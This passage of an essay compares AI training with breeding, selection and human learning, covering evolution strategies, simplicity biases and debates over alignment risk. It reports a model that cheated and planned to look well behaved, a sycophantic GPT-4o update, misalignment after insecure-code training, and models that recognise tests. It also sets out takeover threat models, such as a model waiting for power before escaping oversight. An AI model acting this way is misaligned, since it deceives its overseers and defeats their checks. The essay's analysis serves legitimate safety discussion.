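Here, εᵢ is the random change that produced variant i, zᵢ is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a model with one weight scores 10. Raising the weight by 1 gives a variant that scores 9, and lowering it by 1 gives a variant that scores 7. A breeder would keep the original. The formula gives z values of +1 and −1, so the average of zᵢεᵢ is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1 and the weight rises by α. If α is small enough, the new model may beat the original, although both variants were worse.

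*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that, in two language models and a small image classifier, the variants scored worse than the model they came from for nearly all of the training, yet that model kept improving. The experiments therefore compare a rough estimate of the gradient with an exact one, and provide less evidence about true selection among variants.

Scoring whole variants has one advantage over learning from separate examples. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) concerns getting models to recognise what they know, which requires comparing a model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Standard gradient descent treats these as unrelated examples, but a score for the whole variant can take both into account. Muir's family records similarly reflected each hen's effect on her cage mates as well as her own laying.

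### Knowing an aim and acting on it

A dog's genes can make it enjoy human company, but they contain no concept of what people want from a dog. A language model can describe its developers' aims in detail, so developers have tools that breeders lack. They can write down the character they want and train the model on the description, or have a model judge answers against written principles. Inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction that permits cheating to change what the model learns, also works only if the model understands that instruction.

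Understanding an aim does not make a model pursue it. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the words of swindlers as well as honest doctors, so it could memorise a description of good behaviour word for word and still play a villain convincingly. Training also has to connect the concept of good behaviour to what the model does.

Training sometimes seems to produce models that act on their developers' aims. Many models respond to a distressed user's irrational belief by gently questioning it, which requires recognising the belief and responding usefully. Models can also fail by endorsing the belief, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. The model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding experiment used what it knew about its developers' wishes to plan how to look well behaved. Asking a model about its developers' aims therefore tests only its knowledge. A better test would put it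 in situations where following those aims means giving up something that training has rewarded, such as a high score.

This difference makes training a better way than breeding to specify what people want, but it also makes pretence possible. A fox could not have faked tameness to please Belyaev, because it did not know what he was selecting for.

### Tiger stripes and the starting point

Duncan Sabien of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered the breeding comparison with the example of tigers, argues that the comparison makes training look safer than it is. Dog breeders start with a familiar animal whose main traits are fixed and whose variation is fairly predictable, and each step of breeding can change it only so much. He thinks AI systems have no such fixed core, so they can vary in many more ways that nobody is watching.

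In the tiger example, developers are in the position of the deer, which "test" tigers by trying to spot them. Even a deer that fully understood its test could not predict that tigers would look brightly coloured to other animals. Sabien thinks developers have similar blind spots and may discover a model's equivalent of orange fur only when it starts to matter.

One reader pointed out that natural selection did hide tigers from their prey. Taken at face value, the example suggests that developers will get the qualities they test for, along with some oddities elsewhere. Davis asked which of those oddities would matter. Chatbots have led people to use the word "delve" more often, which is unintended but does little harm. To argue that the result would be a catastrophe, Sabien also needs to show that some of the traits developers don't test for are dangerous. The hens that killed their cage mates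 show that selection can produce dangerous traits even in a familiar species, but not how often to expect them.

Sabien's point about starting points applies best to pretraining, which begins with random weights. By the time developers start to reinforce behaviour, the model already imitates mostly human writing. Davis thinks people can learn a good deal about such a model from its training data.

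*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) suggests that a large pretrained model may resemble a varied breeding stock. The method randomly alters copies of the model's weights, keeps the variants that do best on a task, and combines their answers by vote. It worked about as well as standard training methods in large models, but in small models good variants were too rare to find by chance.

However, the gains may not come from specialists hidden among the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) applies random biases to a model's output instead, then selects and votes in the same way. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. Either way, much of the apparent new ability was probably already available in the pretrained model. That supports Davis on abilities, but does not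 show that the model's range of motives is equally familiar or benign. Human writing includes many cruel characters, and training on insecure code seems to have led models to behave like some of them.

### Simple functions and wanted functions

Davis's main answer to Sabien is that training favours simple solutions. Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to correspond to more settings than complicated ones.

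A toy model shows the imbalance. Its output is a × b × input, where a and b are whole numbers from −3 to 3. Of the 49 possible settings, 13 make the output zero for every input, because a or b is zero. Only two multiply the input by 9. A setting picked at random is therefore more than six times as likely to always output zero as to multiply the input by 9.

According to the "volume hypothesis", this imbalance explains why neural networks generalise, and gradient descent is not essential. If so, drawing random weights until one set fits the data should work about as well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that generalisation under this procedure gets worse as networks become wider and better as they become deeper. Both the training method and the network's design therefore seem to matter when predicting behaviour outside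 the training data.

Davis also cites evidence that training results are fairly regular. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that continuous paths of low error connect the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data develop internal representations similar enough for one model to use another's without extra training. Davis adds that if training were as chaotic as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, it would be hard to explain how current chatbot training methods work at all.

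These results are evidence against extreme unpredictability, but weaker evidence about how models behave in unfamiliar conditions. Two models can have equally low error on the same data and still differ on a question the data do not cover. Sabien accepts that networks tend to learn simple functions but thinks this tendency is too weak to solve the problem. He imagines a solid object with a simple cross-section but a strange shape in the third dimension, which nobody has checked.

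Another member of the institute's staff gave a better reply, that the simplest function might not be the one the developers want. Suppose developers train a classifier to recognise tanks, but all their photographs with tanks were taken by day and all those without by night. The simplest rule that fits is to check how bright the picture is. Repeating the training would probably give the same wrong rule every time, so regularity would not help.

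Real image classifiers do something similar. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that they often rely on patterns that predict the right label but make no sense to people. An attacker can alter those patterns slightly and make the classifier give a wrong answer, although the picture looks the same to a person.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Davis accepts that developers may choose the wrong data and thinks the danger from superintelligent AI is real. If he is right about simplicity, the useful question is what rule the data imply, and developers can study that question before they build more capable systems. The staff member doubts whether they can answer it well enough in time.

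### When the animal outgrows the breeder

Bulls are stronger than farmers, but farmers decide where bulls live, whether they mate and when they die. No breed has become capable enough to take such decisions away from people, but a superhuman AI might. A defender of the evolution argument says the breeding comparison leaves out this possibility.

According to this objection, conditions changed for humans as they gained the ability to reshape their surroundings, so modern people have many more ways than hunter-gatherers did to satisfy a taste for sweet food. A chatbot, like a hunter-gatherer, has few ways to pursue whatever training has led it to want, apart from being a good assistant. If it could run its own technology and escape human oversight, it might find much better ways.

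Testing for this in advance is difficult. Developers could increase a model's power gradually, but the objector compares this to checking a general's loyalty by giving him one battalion at a time. A disloyal general would behave well until he had enough troops to win. Developers could instead fake an opportunity to seize power, but that would be like testing how a man would rule by telling him he is now emperor of the galaxy, which he wouldn't believe.

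General aims are especially likely to lead to new behaviour when more options become available. People have always feared disease, but for most of history they could do little about it. Once they understood how diseases spread, they wiped out smallpox using methods their ancestors had never used. A participant in the same debate replied that the motive was old, and that people thousands of years ago would have recognised it and perhaps cheered for the doctors. This reply would be reassuring about an AI whose motives people already understood. If they had seen only its behaviour, they would have as much trouble predicting what it would do with new options as someone watching hunter-gatherers would have predicting vaccination.

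Supporters of the breeding comparison answer that developers can train aims and abilities together. People who bred dogs for intelligence could keep selecting for friendliness over many generations, and could stop if the dogs became less friendly. Developers could alternate training for ability with training for character and pause between steps to check the result. Christiano's argument also relies on careful selection continuing as abilities rise.

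How much a pause helps depends on how many faults the checks catch. As an invented example, suppose developers raise a model's abilities in 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. If the checks catch 80% of faults, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If they catch 99%, it is about 1%. But if the faults show only once the model has enough power to act on them, the checks may catch none, and the chance is 64%. Pausing is clearly worthwhile for faults that show early, but it adds little for those the checks cannot reveal.

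The harm also depends on how exact an AI's goals have to be. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that a good future requires 100 bits of information about those goals, which would narrow the possibilities to about one in 10³⁰. Ordinary research might supply only a few of those bits. The optimist suspects that a much wider range of goals would be acceptable, and that an AI with roughly the right ones would still preserve much of what people value. Breeding cannot settle this disagreement, because an owner can restrain a dog that is only roughly obedient, which limits the harm it does.

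### Recognising a test

A hen may behave differently in a single-bird cage than in a crowded one, but not because she knows she is being tested. Language models sometimes do recognise tests, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did. The general knowledge that lets a model understand its developers' aims probably also helps it recognise their tests, so it would be hard to remove only its ability to recognise tests.

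Unlike breeding, training could accidentally strengthen a model's tendency to notice when it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it notices signs of a test, and developers reward good behaviour in tests, they may reinforce the noticing along with the behaviour.

Hen breeders who doubted their single-cage records could move the trials to working farms. Developers can do something similar for everyday tasks by building tests from real conversations, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from normal use. But developers are worse off than breeders in testing for the most serious risks, because they cannot safely give a model a real chance to seize power. The tests that matter most may therefore also be the easiest to recognise. Examining the model's internal activity is a partial alternative.

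Children can also recognise a test. Sabien compares models to children who obey the rules while adults are watching but develop different values, though he warns against concluding that current models are self-aware.

### Learning within a human lifetime

Some researchers, including Quintin Pope, think human learning is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection or breeding. Pope is a leading proponent of shard theory. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with him, describes the theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and learning within a human lifetime. A brain and a model both change in many small steps, in response to wrong predictions and rewards, and the changes accumulate in one individual.

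In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes expects people to design most of the learning algorithm and understand it, even if they use an automatic search to find the best settings. Natural selection produced the brain's learning algorithm without a designer.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly outrun the methods that keep AI under control, as human abilities outran natural selection. Pope estimates that a brain making only two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while in that time natural selection slightly changes how common some genes are. In most species, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reached the next generation,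 culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

Pope thinks this explains the human leap and that AI training has no comparable gap to close. Developers do not run billions of steps of learning inside a model, delete the result, and then make one small change to the next model. He still thinks very fast progress is possible, for example if AIs do AI research, but he expects it to happen differently and leave more room for experiments.

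Newer models complicate his argument because they often reason at length before answering. A critic suggested that a long chain of reasoning is a kind of learning inside learning, which would make natural selection a reasonable comparison. One reply was that developers can train on the contents of the reasoning, whereas an animal's experiences are not written into its genes. In the forum discussion *natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner (2023) suggested that evolution may be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of learning about how to learn. The appropriate comparison may therefore change as developers change their methods.

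Some results that researchers have already seen would also be hard to predict from how people learn. After training on 6,000 examples of faulty code, GPT-4o sometimes praised the enslavement of humanity. Few people would do the same after a short job writing such code. A model's character seems easier to change than an adult's, at least by this kind of training.

The main weakness of the comparison with upbringing is that developers decide what to reward, whereas neither people nor their parents choose a person's inborn rewards. Upbringing may be the better model of how a mind changes in response to rewards, but it offers little guidance on what happens when someone designs those rewards badly, as OpenAI did when it gave too much weight to users' approval.
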